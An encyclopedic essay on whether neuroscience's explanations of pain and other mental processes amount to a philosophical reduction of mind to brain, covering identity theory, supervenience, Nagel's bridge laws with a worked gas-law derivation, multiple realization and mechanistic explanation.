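# Scientific and philosophical reduction of the mind to the brain

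## Two senses of reducing a mental process to a brain process

In philosophy, to reduce Xs to Ys is to show that Xs are in some way nothing but Ys. Philosophers have said that heat reduces to the motion of molecules, genes to stretches of DNA, and the mind to the brain. The claim about the mind can be about either of two kinds of reduction. A scientific reduction explains the laws or processes that one science describes by those of a more basic science. For example, neuroscientists account for memory, vision or pain by describing what neurons do, much as physicists account for the behaviour of gases by describing molecules. A philosophical reduction would show that a mental process, such as pain, is nothing over and above activity in the brain, with no aspect of it left out. Few people in the debate doubt that neuroscience will go on explaining more of the mind. The disagreement is about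 whether such explanations could ever amount to a philosophical reduction, especially of the way a pain feels to the person who has it.

### A hand on a stove

When a cook's hand touches a hot stove, nociceptors (nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals) turn the heat into electrical signals. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* describes the next steps for a burned foot, which are broadly the same for a hand. Sensory neurons carry the signals into the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord. From there, some signals pass through intermediate neurons to motor neurons, which make the muscles jerk the limb away. Some impulses also travel back along side branches of the nerve toward the wound, where they trigger the release of chemicals that widen the blood vessels, and the skin reddens and swells. The remaining signals cross to the other side of the cord and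 climb to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the cortex.

The account also covers some of what the cook would report. A burn may cause a sharp, well-located pain and then a slower one. *The effect of spinal manipulative therapy on experimentally induced pain*, a literature review, attributes the sharp pain to Aδ nerve fibres and the slower pain to C-fibres. According to *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception*, Aδ fibres conduct at 20 to 30 metres per second and C-fibres at 0.5 to 2. Over a metre of nerve, the fast signal therefore takes at most a twentieth of a second, and the slow one takes half a second to two seconds.

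The jerk of the hand is distinct from the pain. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* notes that heat triggers the same withdrawal reflex in anaesthetized animals as in awake ones, so the spinal process explains the movement whether or not there is any pain.

Suppose neuroscientists finish explaining what produces the cook's pain, down to the last synapse in the cortex. However detailed their description of the nerves, we could not tell from it whether the pain is the cortical activity itself or something further that the activity always produces.

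### Experience, physicalism and the weakness of supervenience

The puzzle about what the pain is concerns experience, or what it is like to be in a mental state. The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. David Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) gives as examples the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet and the smell of mothballs. Many writers call this phenomenal consciousness. A pain also has a function. It makes the cook complain, run cold water and keep away from stoves. Describing that function seems to be a different task from describing how the pain feels, and much of the dispute is over whether it really is.

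Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. Saul Kripke illustrated it by imagining that God, having settled the microscopic features of the universe and the laws governing them, had no work left to do. On this view, once every particle of the cook and the kitchen is in place, so is the pain, and no extra law is needed to make the burn hurt.

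Property dualists think it did take something extra, though they need not believe in souls. They hold that the brain is a physical thing with two sorts of properties: physical ones, such as mass, temperature and patterns of firing, and mental ones, such as being in pain. In their view, being in pain is distinct from the firing even if the two never occur apart.

A physicalist can identify pain with something in the brain either as a kind or as a single event. Type identity is the claim that a kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres. This is poor physiology, since C-fibres run through the cook's arm, not the brain. Polger and Sufka (2004), in *Closing the Gap on Pain*, advise reading the example as a placeholder for whatever neural process a future neuroscience settles on. Token identity is the weaker claim that each single mental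 event is some physical event. The cook's pain at noon may be an event in the cook's cortex, and an octopus's pain an event in very different tissue, even if no neural kind covers both.

Some physicalists hoped that supervenience, a weaker relation than identity, would be enough. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Philosophers first applied the idea to values. Two paintings that match in every physical respect must be equally beautiful, although beauty is not a distribution of pigments. Likewise, if pain supervenes on the brain, and two cooks' brains match in every physical respect, then either both cooks are in pain or neither is.

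Supervenience is not enough for physicalism, because it is also compatible with a view called emergent property dualism. *Reduction, Emergence and Other Recent Options on the Mind/Body Problem* (Van Gulick 2001) describes this as the view that mental properties owe their existence to a physical base but are something over and above it. In a world where this view is true, a law of nature could produce pain, as a new, nonphysical property, whenever neurons reach a certain organization. Removing the neurons would end the pain, and rebuilding them in the same way would bring the same pain back. Matching cooks would always feel alike, so supervenience would hold as firmly as any law of nature. But physicalism would be false, because the pain would be an addition to the physical facts. Even Jaegwon Kim, who did more than anyone to bring supervenience into the debate, later conceded that it was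 too weak.

Saying that the brain consists only of physical parts doesn't help either. Van Gulick points out that even if every part has physical properties, it doesn't follow that the parts, or the brain they compose, have only physical properties.

Some philosophers, including Chalmers, require a stronger form of supervenience, on which a mental difference without a physical one would be logically impossible, not just contrary to natural law. This excludes emergent property dualism, on which the law linking brain to mind might have failed to hold, leaving a physically identical cook who felt nothing. But Van Gulick seems right to ask what link, short of identity, could support so strong a connection. Whatever the answer, that link would provide the explanation, and supervenience would merely follow from it.

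### What "nothing over and above" can demand

The phrase owes much of its influence to J.J.C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes. In *Sensations and brain processes* (1959), Smart used it to mean strict identity, the relation between 7 and the smallest prime number greater than 5. He observed that you can correlate footprints with burglars, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with himself, so anyone who says sensations are correlated with brain processes is already treating them as two things. Smart compared this identity to that of lightning and an electrical discharge, which are one thing. He did not think that statements about aches could be translated into statements about neurons. People who know nothing about brains can report their aches, just as people talked about lightning before anyone knew of electricity.

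Other writers want a reduction to be intelligible, so that the facts about the brain make it clear why one experience occurs rather than another or none. The physiologist Charles Sherrington wrote in 1947 that every step from sunlight entering the eye to the electrical disturbance in the cortex is straightforward physical causation, but that the seeing of the sun, which follows, is "quite inexplicable to us". U.T. Place quotes this passage in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) in order to argue against it. Philosophers now call the apparent failure of facts about the brain to explain experience the explanatory gap.

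The reduction of genes to DNA meets this demand. Chalmers argues that someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asks why it is a gene has misunderstood the word, because being a gene is doing that job. Someone who accepts a full account of how the brain registers, sorts and reports a burn can still ask why it hurts without any comparable misunderstanding, though the question may have an answer.

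Completeness requires the reduction to account for every aspect of the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* finds this requirement for reductive explanations in the work of Joseph Levine and Chalmers. The burn illustrates how a good explanation can fall short of it. Conduction speeds fully explain why the cook feels one pain after the other, but they don't explain why the first pain has its pricking quality.

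A reduction can meet one of these demands without meeting another. A large group of physicalists, called type-B materialists in Chalmers (2002), *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, accept identity without intelligibility. Most of them hold that pain is a brain process, roughly as water is H2O, but that no amount of reasoning from the facts about the brain would reveal this. Digestion is intelligible without type identity. There may be many physiological ways to digest, in which case digestion in general is not any one physiological process, but a physiologist can still explain in full how a given system digests. Demon possession, one of Van Gulick's examples, left no remainder once doctors recognized the cases as mental illness, because there were no demons, not because demons turned out to be identical with anything.

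Even if mental processes are brain processes, they might have irreducibly mental properties, and Smart thought this was the strongest objection. For example, having an orange after-image, the patch of colour that can linger after a bright light, might be a brain process with an irreducibly mental property, its felt orangeness, by which the person picks it out. Smart replied that the person reports only that something is going on *like* what goes on when an orange is really there in good light. This report leaves open whether the something is physical and whether it has any special mental property. The reply works only if people can notice that two states are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart admitted he was not sure that they can.

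The objection is strongest against token identity. If the cook's pain is one particular event in the cortex, that event may have a felt property as well as its physical ones, so a property dualist can accept token identity without giving up dualism. An identity between the properties themselves rules out a separate felt property, because hurting would just be a certain pattern of firing. We may still lack an explanation, since we could know that the identity is true without being able to see why that pattern should feel the way it does.

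### One word, several distinctions

"Philosophical reduction" has no fixed technical meaning, and authors distinguish it from scientific reduction in different ways and under different names. Van Gulick sorts reductions by what they relate. Ontological reduction relates items in the world, such as objects, properties, events or processes, while representational reduction relates theories, concepts or models. Van Gulick warns that people in the debate often "talk past one another" because they do not keep these apart, especially in discussions between scientists and philosophers.

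Philosophers disagree within each side of the division. On the ontological side, they have defended five relations as the link: elimination, identity, composition, supervenience and realization, the last being the relation of a physical state to the role it plays, as when hardware runs a program. The representational side includes deriving one theory from another using bridge laws, which link the terms of the two theories, and a stricter demand that the derivation rely only on reasoning about concepts. Van Gulick's division therefore differs from the one between scientific and philosophical reduction. The demand for intelligibility is clearly philosophical, but it concerns what we can work out from what, and in its strictest form it falls on the representational side. Smart's identity falls on the ontological side.

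Understanding nonreductive physicalism requires this distinction. Van Gulick holds this position and describes it as more or less the majority view among philosophers of mind at the time. Its defenders hold that physical states realize every mental state, but they deny that physics could replace psychological concepts and theories. Anyone who takes "irreducible" to mean "not physical" will mistake them for dualists.

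According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors call representational reduction "epistemological reduction", a name also used for the replacement of an older theory by a better one. In IAI's *Could consciousness be a brain process?*, the philosopher John Heil accepts only one of Van Gulick's two uses of "reduction", in which it relates explanations or predicates, never properties. Tables are irreducible in this sense because nobody can derive the truths about tables from the truths about particles. Tables may still be clouds of particles, and Heil sees no reason to treat consciousness differently. John Searle distinguishes causal from ontological reduction, and a critic objects in *Searle on consciousness and dualism* that this changes what philosophers ordinarily mean by "reduction".

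Some texts move directly from one sense of reduction to the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* introduces the claim that all sciences are reducible to physics, then adds that people usually take this claim about sciences to entail that all phenomena, including consciousness, are identical to physical phenomena. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 book set the terms for later work on theory reduction, used both senses. In one place he writes that explaining headaches means finding the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions in which they occur. In another he writes that a reducing science appears to treat traits that look plainly different as "really identical". A dualist can welcome the discovery of the conditions for headaches but must reject the identity.

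### The disputed inference

Written out in premises, the step from scientific to philosophical reduction runs as follows:

1. Brain process B scientifically explains mental process M.
2. Whatever B scientifically explains is nothing over and above B.
3. So M, its felt character included, is nothing over and above B.

The argument is valid as long as M stands for the same thing throughout, which is hard to ensure. Chalmers complains of papers that begin with the mystery of subjective feeling and end with a theory of how the brain makes information available for report. If M stands for the cook's ability to notice and report the burn in premise (1), but for the feeling of pain in (3), the conclusion does not follow.

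Premise (2) is also false as stated, since a burglar can explain a footprint without being the footprint. A defender of the inference therefore has to say which explanations imply identity. Place tried to do this by comparing lightning with the tides. The phases of the moon correlate with the tides as reliably as moving electric charges correlate with lightning, yet nobody treats a record of the tides as a record of the moon. For Place, the difference is that moving charges directly explain what people observe when they report a flash, whereas the moon acts on the water and not on the person measuring it. By this test, consciousness is a brain process if physiologists can use events in the brain to explain what people report about their own experience.

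This is a much better premise than (2), though it relies heavily on reports. A critic can agree that brain processes explain everything the cook says about the burn but deny that the cook's words were what needed explaining. Polger and Sufka repair the premise differently, by asking for an explanation that covers several levels of mechanism and is part of a general background theory, because accepting such a theory means accepting certain identities. For example, a chemist who has accepted atomic theory cannot sensibly wonder whether gold is the element with atomic number 79. They admit that neuroscience has no comparable theory yet, and they look to evolutionary theory for some of the support.

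Type-A materialists, as Chalmers calls them, include Daniel Dennett and David Lewis. They can accept (1), (3), and a suitably repaired version of (2). They hold that an account of everything a pain does, including the cook's access to it and talk about it, leaves nothing else to explain. They must show that the felt character of pain is nothing beyond what pain does, and Chalmers thinks that most of their arguments assume this at the crucial point. Type-C materialists, a related group, concede that (1) is not yet true of experience but expect it to become true.

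Emergent property dualists reject (2), repaired or not. They can accept (1) if explaining the pain means stating what causes it and under which laws, but they will add that an effect is not its cause. Searle also denies that a causal explanation settles the matter, but he rejects dualism. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (Searle 2012), he holds that neuronal processes cause all our mental phenomena and that the brain realizes those phenomena as higher-level features of itself. Nonreductive physicalists reject (2) as a claim about kinds, but they accept that each particular pain involves nothing beyond what physical states realize.

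Chalmers denies (1) when M is an experience. He argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and that explaining these does not suffice to explain consciousness. Type-B materialists also deny (1), if "explains" means that the felt character could be worked out from the facts about the brain, but they still believe (3). They need another reason for it, and Smart had offered one decades earlier. No conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences are effects of the brain that cause nothing themselves, so Smart appealed to simplicity. The identity theory avoids the many unexplained laws that dualists need to connect sensations to brain processes.

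So rejecting (1) does not show that (3) is false. To get from there to dualism, Chalmers has to add the premise that what cannot be physically explained is not physical. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* lists Frank Jackson (1982) and Chalmers (1996) as taking that further step, and Levine, Colin McGinn and Scott Sturgeon as refusing it. McGinn's reason is that human beings may have the wrong sort of mind for the problem, so the cook's pain could be an aspect of physical reality even if no human being ever forms the concepts needed to understand how.

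## How one scientific theory reduces to another

Whether a scientific reduction could show that pain is nothing more than brain activity depends on what a scientific reduction is. Most philosophers start from Ernest Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961), even if they go on to criticize it. Nagel defines reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory. On his account, explaining a law means deducing it from other laws together with any assumptions the case requires.

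Sometimes the two theories share a vocabulary. Galileo described how bodies fall near the ground, and Newton's mechanics covered both falling bodies and planets in terms that Galileo already used, such as distance and time. Reduction is harder when the older theory has its own terms. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, has laws about temperature, but "temperature" is not one of the basic terms of mechanics. Apart from some trivial cases, nobody can validly deduce a conclusion about temperature from premises that never mention it.

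Nagel therefore set two conditions. Extra assumptions must connect each missing term to terms of the reducing theory (connectability), and the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory and these assumptions (derivability). Philosophers now call the assumptions bridge laws.

### The gas laws, line by line

Nagel's main example is the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Imagine a sealed cube with volume V and sides of length L, containing N nitrogen molecules, each of mass m. The molecules are perfectly elastic and tiny compared with the distances between them, and they exert forces only when they collide. One of them is moving towards the right-hand wall at speed u.

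1. The molecule rebounds at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mu.
2. It travels to the opposite wall and back, a distance of 2L, before it hits the right-hand wall again. It therefore hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds.
3. Its average force on the wall is 2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L. Spread over the wall's area, L², this makes a pressure of mu²/V.
4. All N molecules together exert a pressure P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u² over the molecules.
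5. The molecules move in three dimensions and favour no direction, so ⟨u²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average square of their full speed. Hence PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩.
6. The average kinetic energy of a molecule, E, is ½m⟨v²⟩. Hence PV = ⅔NE.

Line 5 rests on a statistical assumption, because nobody can track the individual molecules. In Nagel's version, a molecule is equally likely to have any combination of position in the container and velocity, subject to limits on the total energy. The rest of the derivation uses Newtonian mechanics.

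Line 6 is the kinetic law, and it does not mention temperature. Experimenters had reached a different law by measuring gases: PV = NkT. This is the ideal gas law, in which T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the two equations side by side in a survey of famous reductions, Churchland and Churchland (1999), *Intertheoretic Reduction*. The equations have the same form, except that one has ⅔E where the other has kT. So the ideal gas law follows from the kinetic law if we add one more premise:

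E = (3/2)kT

This is the bridge law. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, it gives each molecule an average kinetic energy of 1.5 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so this energy corresponds to a speed of about 517 metres per second. Oxygen molecules have the same average energy at this temperature, but they are heavier, so their typical speed is about 484 metres per second.

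E includes only the kinetic energy of movement from place to place. Nitrogen molecules also spin, but the energy of their spinning adds nothing to the pressure. The textbook statement that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy is therefore slightly imprecise, even for the gas in this example.

We found the bridge law by asking what would make the derivation work, since mechanics alone did not yield it. This looks like cheating. Nagel admits that if the ideal gas law were the only result, physicists would dismiss the theory as "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". But the theory has many other results. If we drop the assumptions that molecules have negligible size and do not attract one another, we can derive van der Waals's law, which fits real gases better than the ideal gas law does. The theory also involves Avogadro's number, which fixes the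 number of molecules in a given volume of gas. Physicists have calculated Avogadro's number from heat measurements, the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid, and the structure of crystals, and the values agree well.

### Meaning, convention or fact

According to Nagel, a bridge law could be a statement about meanings, a convention or a factual hypothesis. He quickly rules out the first option for the bridge law about gases, E = (3/2)kT. Many people who say that the milk is at 10 °C understand what they are saying without ever having heard of molecules, and no physicist has established the equation by analysing the word "temperature".

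It is harder to decide whether the bridge law is a convention or a factual claim. If the kinetic theory could be connected with experiment only through this law, nobody could test the law, because the only way to find E would be to measure the temperature and apply the law. Physicists would be stipulating that temperature measures molecular energy. But the theory also connects E with other measurable things, such as viscosity and the flow of heat. Physicists can calculate E from those and check whether it is proportional to temperature, and in that case the bridge law is a hypothesis that could turn out false. Nagel concludes that the law's status depends on how one sets out the theory.

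Even if physicists now define "temperature" as molecular energy, the reduction still needs a bridge law, as Nagel pointed out. The law we derive with the new definition is written the same way as the one experimenters established with thermometers, but it is a different law. To derive the experimenters' law, we have to assume, as a bridge law, that whatever has a temperature in the old sense also has the matching temperature in the new sense.

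If a bridge law is a fact, it could be either a correlation or an identity, and for the mind this distinction matters more than anything else in Nagel's model. E = (3/2)kT might describe a correlation between two properties, a gas's temperature and the energy of its molecules, which always rise and fall together. Or it might describe a single property that has two names.

The derivation works whether temperature is mean kinetic energy or only corresponds to it. We turn the kinetic law into the ideal gas law by replacing ⅔E with kT, which is safe as long as the two never differ. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, make the same point about genes. The concept from molecular biology must apply to exactly the same things as the concept "gene", but it need not have the same meaning. For each concept F of the reduced theory, there must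 be a concept P of the reducing theory such that anything is F if and only if it is P. This condition can hold whether or not being F is the same as being P.

### A reduction that a dualist could accept

Suppose psychologists establish that people with headaches become irritable. Neuroscientists then discover a brain state H that occurs in all and only the people who have headaches, and a brain state R that occurs in all and only the people who are irritable. They also find that people in H go into R. The psychological law follows from this last finding and the two correlations, which serve as bridge laws, so Nagel's conditions hold and the reduction succeeds. Yet all these premises could be true in a world where a headache is a nonphysical property that some law of nature attaches to H. They could even be true in a world where the headache causes nothing and all its apparent effects are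 produced by H.

Nagel's own discussion of headaches is compatible with this. He was answering the philosopher Brand Blanshard, who had argued that psychology is independent of physics because a headache is not an arrangement of particles in the skull. Nagel replied that reduction is a relation between sets of statements, and that we can't settle whether it is possible by inspecting the "natures" of headaches and particles. He did not claim that a headache is an arrangement of particles. Even a full list of the conditions for headaches would state only when they occur, "as a matter of sheer contingent fact". It would not show that "headache" means the same as some physiological expression, or that the connection is logically necessary.

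Nagel's conditions for reduction could be met even if property dualism is true. Chalmers, a property dualist, expects there to be fundamental laws that specify how experiences depend on physical properties. If those laws are precise enough, they can serve as bridge laws, though Chalmers would not call the result a reduction.

Nagel (1970) later wrote that bridge laws state either identities between properties or lawlike relations between the sets of things that have them. Some of his successors accept only identities. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, holds that a reduction has ontological significance only if it identifies the higher-level properties with complexes of lower-level ones. On this stricter definition, a reduction of pain would show that pain is nothing more than a brain process. But this gives the physicalist no new argument, because the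 derivation now has that identity as a premise. A dualist who doubts the identity will deny that anyone has carried out the reduction.

### Deriving a corrected version of the old theory

Another problem with Nagel's model, unrelated to the mind, is that many reduced theories are false. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration. According to Newton's theory, its acceleration increases as it gets closer to the centre of the Earth. The acceleration differs by only about three parts in 100,000 between the top and bottom of a 100-metre tower, but this makes the two theories inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* notes that we can derive only an approximation to Galileo's law from Newton's theory. Nagel accepted this in 1970 and proposed including the approximations among the auxiliary assumptions.

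Kenneth Schaffner had already suggested a different repair in 1967. On his account, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory rather than the old theory itself, using bridge laws where necessary. The corrected version must be strongly analogous to the old theory and make more accurate predictions in almost all cases. It must also explain why the old theory was wrong and why it still worked so well. The old theory of falling bodies worked well because a body's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes during a short fall.

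Clifford Hooker, the Churchlands and John Bickle went further, in an approach philosophers call the New Wave. They require scientists to construct the corrected version, or "image", entirely in the vocabulary of the reducing theory, so the deduction needs no bridge laws. For the gas, the deduction would be complete at PV = ⅔NE. We then pair the old terms with the new ones, such as "temperature" with the appropriate multiple of E, to show that the image can do everything the old law did.

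The image can resemble the old theory more or less closely, so cases range from smooth reduction to elimination. Churchland and Churchland place temperature at the smooth end, along with light, which physicists identified with electromagnetic waves. Newton's mechanics is in the middle. At speeds far below that of light, special relativity yields laws that no experiment could distinguish from Newton's. But Newton thought that a body simply has a certain mass and length, whereas in relativity it has them only relative to a frame of reference. Phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, is at the elimination end. The oxygen theory contained nothing resembling it, so chemists concluded that it did not exist. The Churchlands suggest that beliefs and the will may also turn out not to exist.

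On their view, identities result from a successful reduction and are not used in the derivation. If the image is close enough to the old theory, we may conclude that the old and new terms refer to the same things.

Endicott (1998) argues in *Collapse of the New Wave* that very little here is new. The corrected version, the strong analogy and the range of cases were all in Schaffner's model or easy to extract from it. The exception is the rule about vocabulary, which Endicott thinks conflicts with how sciences develop. Molecular biologists came up with the "cistron", their refined counterpart of the gene, by looking for something that did the job of Mendel's genes, not by thinking about molecules alone. If the concepts of the two theories shape each other in this way, it is hard to see how the image could belong to the reducing theory alone.

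Endicott's main objection is a dilemma. If the image is very unlike the old theory, then scientists have replaced the old theory, and it is a mistake to call this a "bumpy" reduction. If the image is very like the old theory, the New Wave account justifies identifying the old properties with the new ones. But these identities are bridge laws, so the account returns to Nagel's model and its problems. In *Post-structuralist angst* (2001), Endicott makes the same objection to Bickle's later version, which treats theories as mathematical structures instead of sets of sentences.

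The dilemma seems sound, but it does not undermine one New Wave idea, that we first establish a close match between theories and then use it to justify an identity. This idea gives the physicalist little help with pain, though. If dualists are right that exact laws tie experiences to brain states, neuroscientists should be able to construct a perfectly smooth image of the psychology of pain. The match would be just as close as if pain were a brain state, so physicalists need some further reason to favour identity over correlation.

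### Pain in octopuses and Martians

The best-known objection to bridge laws between psychology and neuroscience is that none exist. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought such a state very unlikely to exist. If he was right, pain is multiply realized, meaning that different kinds of physical state underlie it in different creatures.

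Suppose that state A realizes pain in humans and state B realizes it in octopuses. Anything in either state is in pain, but not everything in pain is in state A, because octopuses in pain are in state B. We therefore cannot replace "pain" with "A" in psychological laws, and Nagel's derivation fails.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the reduction can't be saved by saying that a creature is in pain if and only if it is in state A or B, adding further states as needed. In his view, a reduction has to connect the kinds in psychological laws with kinds in physical laws, and a jumble of unrelated states is not a kind. He gave the example of monetary exchange. There may be laws about it, but some exchanges involve strings of shells, others banknotes or a signed cheque, and no law of physics covers all of these and nothing else.

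Kim accepts that such a jumble is not a kind but thinks Fodor drew the wrong conclusion. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examine millions of pieces of jade, all green, and then learn that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws, and jade is not a scientific kind. If pain is A in humans and B in octopuses, and A and B have nothing important in common, then pain is not a scientific kind either. Evidence that pain makes humans anxious would not support any claim about octopuses. Fodor wanted to show that psychology is an independent science, but on Kim's argument it has no unified subject matter.

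Local reduction remains possible. Human pain reduces to A and octopus pain to B, each through its own bridge law. Churchland and Churchland defend this approach with the stock example of reduction, temperature. Temperature is multiply realized too, yet nobody concludes that thermodynamics is irreducible. In a solid, the particles' energy keeps switching between kinetic and potential. In a very hot plasma there are no molecules, and in a vacuum temperature depends on how radiation is distributed over wavelengths.

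The comparison is imperfect because physics provides a reason to group the different cases of temperature together. They all count as temperatures because they interact and obey the same laws of equilibrium. For example, a hot solid and a cool gas exchange heat until their temperatures match. Physicists can also define temperature in general, by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. Nobody has found a comparable neural reason to group human pain with octopus pain, although a more abstract neuroscience might provide one.

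Esfeld and colleagues object that local reduction gives up the general concept of pain, which it was supposed to explain. Once we split pain into "pain in humans" and "pain in octopuses," we can no longer explain why the general concept was so useful. These narrower concepts are also hybrids that nobody could construct from psychology alone. Kim concedes that a multiply realized property does not survive as a significant scientific property. Esfeld and colleagues propose instead that psychologists divide pain into finer subtypes in their own terms, for instance by small differences in what each subtype does, and that each subtype then gets its own bridge law. Psychologists may not be able to find a suitable psychological difference for every physical difference.

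### How common is multiple realization?

This debate assumes that mental kinds are multiply realized, which is an empirical claim. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned that claim in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). Neuroscientists have long identified brain areas partly by what they do, and they routinely compare areas across species. Much of what we know about human vision began with studies of monkeys. This practice would make little sense if the same mental function had quite different neural bases in different species.

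Bechtel and Mundale also think that philosophers have sorted mental states much more coarsely than brain states. For example, we might count human and octopus hunger as the same mental state, despite all the differences in how the two animals look for food and eat it, but treat every difference between their brains as a difference in brain state. This mismatch guarantees multiple realization, which could disappear if we used the same standard for both.

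Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro develop a related doubt in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Not every physical difference counts as a different realization. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't make them different realizations of a corkscrew. Multiple realization requires two systems that do the same thing in relevantly different ways. Polger and Shapiro argue that clear cases in actual brains are much rarer than philosophers have assumed.

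These arguments weaken the case against bridge laws but don't prove that any exist. They also leave open whether some very different creature or machine could feel pain. If every mental kind matched exactly one neural kind, we would have the "if and only if" that Nagel's derivation needs, but a dualist could accept that match too.

### Reduction without physicalism, and physicalism without reduction

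Multiple realization does not threaten physicalism. Shells, banknotes and cheques have no physical kind in common, but nobody concludes that money is a nonphysical substance. Nonreductive physicalists say the same about pain. They can also accept that neuroscientists may explain each instance of pain, since this requires only that a particular brain state is enough for a human to be in pain.

One can also reject both reduction and physicalism. Kim (2000), in *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, describes emergentists as holding that some properties of wholes can be neither predicted nor explained from their underlying conditions. Later theories can undermine such claims. C.D. Broad made one about chemical compounds in 1925, and Nagel replied that we may be able to deduce from the next theory of the atom what we cannot deduce from the current one. By 1961 physicists were already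 deriving parts of chemistry from quantum theory. If emergentists about experience allow that exact laws link each experience to a brain state, those laws can serve as bridge laws, and by Nagel's standard the emergentists have accepted a reduction.

The table takes "scientific reduction" in Nagel's sense, as the derivation of psychological laws from neuroscience with the help of bridge laws.

| | Accepts physicalism | Rejects physicalism |
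|---|---|---|
| **Accepts scientific reduction** | Identity theorists such as Smart; defenders of local reduction, one species at a time | Property dualists who regard the bridge laws as basic laws of nature |
| **Rejects scientific reduction** | Nonreductive physicalists such as Fodor and Van Gulick | Emergentists who deny that there are laws exact enough to serve as bridge laws |

Kim thinks nonreductive physicalism is unstable. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* describes the dilemma as a choice between physicalism and irreducible mental properties, since each rules out the other. The paper proposes that mental properties get all their causal powers from the physical properties that realize them, but are not identical to any of those properties. Pain would then be physical enough to act on the body, even though no bridge law would connect it to a physical property. But the proposal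 works only if having certain physical properties logically guarantees being in pain, which a property dualist will deny.

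## What neuroscience explains about memory, perceived motion and consciousness

Nagel's model requires deriving psychological laws from neural ones. Neuroscientists seldom do this, and they have few exact laws of either kind. When they explain how an animal remembers or sees, they usually describe a mechanism, a set of parts whose organized activities together produce the phenomenon. The philosopher Carl Craver gave an influential account of such explanations in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and William Bechtel has defended a similar one.

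The nerve impulse is a standard example of a mechanistic explanation. A resting neuron has more sodium outside its membrane than inside, and its interior is negatively charged. When incoming signals make the interior less negative, sodium channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the charge briefly reverses. Potassium channels then open, potassium flows out and the membrane returns to rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* uses this case to show that a mechanistic explanation covers several levels: the cell, the proteins that form its channels, and the ions. Researchers can test whether the channels matter by changing how densely they are packed in the membrane and seeing whether the impulse changes.

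### A test for components

Only some parts of a brain belong to the mechanism for any one task, so Craver needed a test to identify them. A part belongs if experimenters can change what the whole mechanism does by changing the part, and can change what the part does by engaging the whole mechanism in the task. For example, if certain cells in the hippocampus, a region deep in the temporal lobe, belong to the mechanism by which a rat learns a maze, then silencing them should impair the learning, stimulating them should alter it, and putting the rat in the maze should change the cells' activity.

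The rat's heart seems to pass this test too. Stopping the heart stops the learning, and a frightening maze makes the heart beat faster. Craver can exclude the heart because stopping it ends everything the rat does, whereas interfering with a real component has a more specific effect. Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a harder problem in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016). Any intervention on the whole also changes some of its parts. The experiments alone therefore can't show that a part's activity helps make up what the whole does, since both could be separate effects of the intervention.

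This limits what we can learn about pain from the test. A property dualist expects certain neurons in the burned cook's cortex to pass both halves of the test. Silencing them would end the pain, and burning the hand makes them fire. But the test applies only to things that are already parts of the whole in question. The dualist agrees that the neurons are parts of the cook and denies that their firing is part of the pain.

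### Whether mechanistic explanation is reduction

Philosophers who accept mechanistic explanation disagree about whether to call it reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver rejects a reductionist reading, while Bechtel and Schaffner seem to allow a conservative one, in which the thing being explained is still real. Craver describes neuroscience as a "mosaic" to which researchers at many levels contribute, none of them privileged. Bechtel calls his own view mechanistic reduction, but he also sees mechanisms as nested within other mechanisms and privileges no level.

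Much of this disagreement is about what "reduction" means. In the broad scientific sense, explaining an impulse by its channels is already a reduction. Craver can accept that explanation but denies that the best explanation is always the one at the lowest level.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that psychologists' descriptions of mental capacities are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps for neuroscientists to fill. They deny being reductionists, but their view conflicts with the older one that psychology is independent of neuroscience. Others doubt that every explanation in neuroscience describes a mechanism. Lauren Ross and Mazviita Chirimuuta point out that modellers sometimes ask why neurons with very different molecules behave alike, and answer by leaving out the molecular details.

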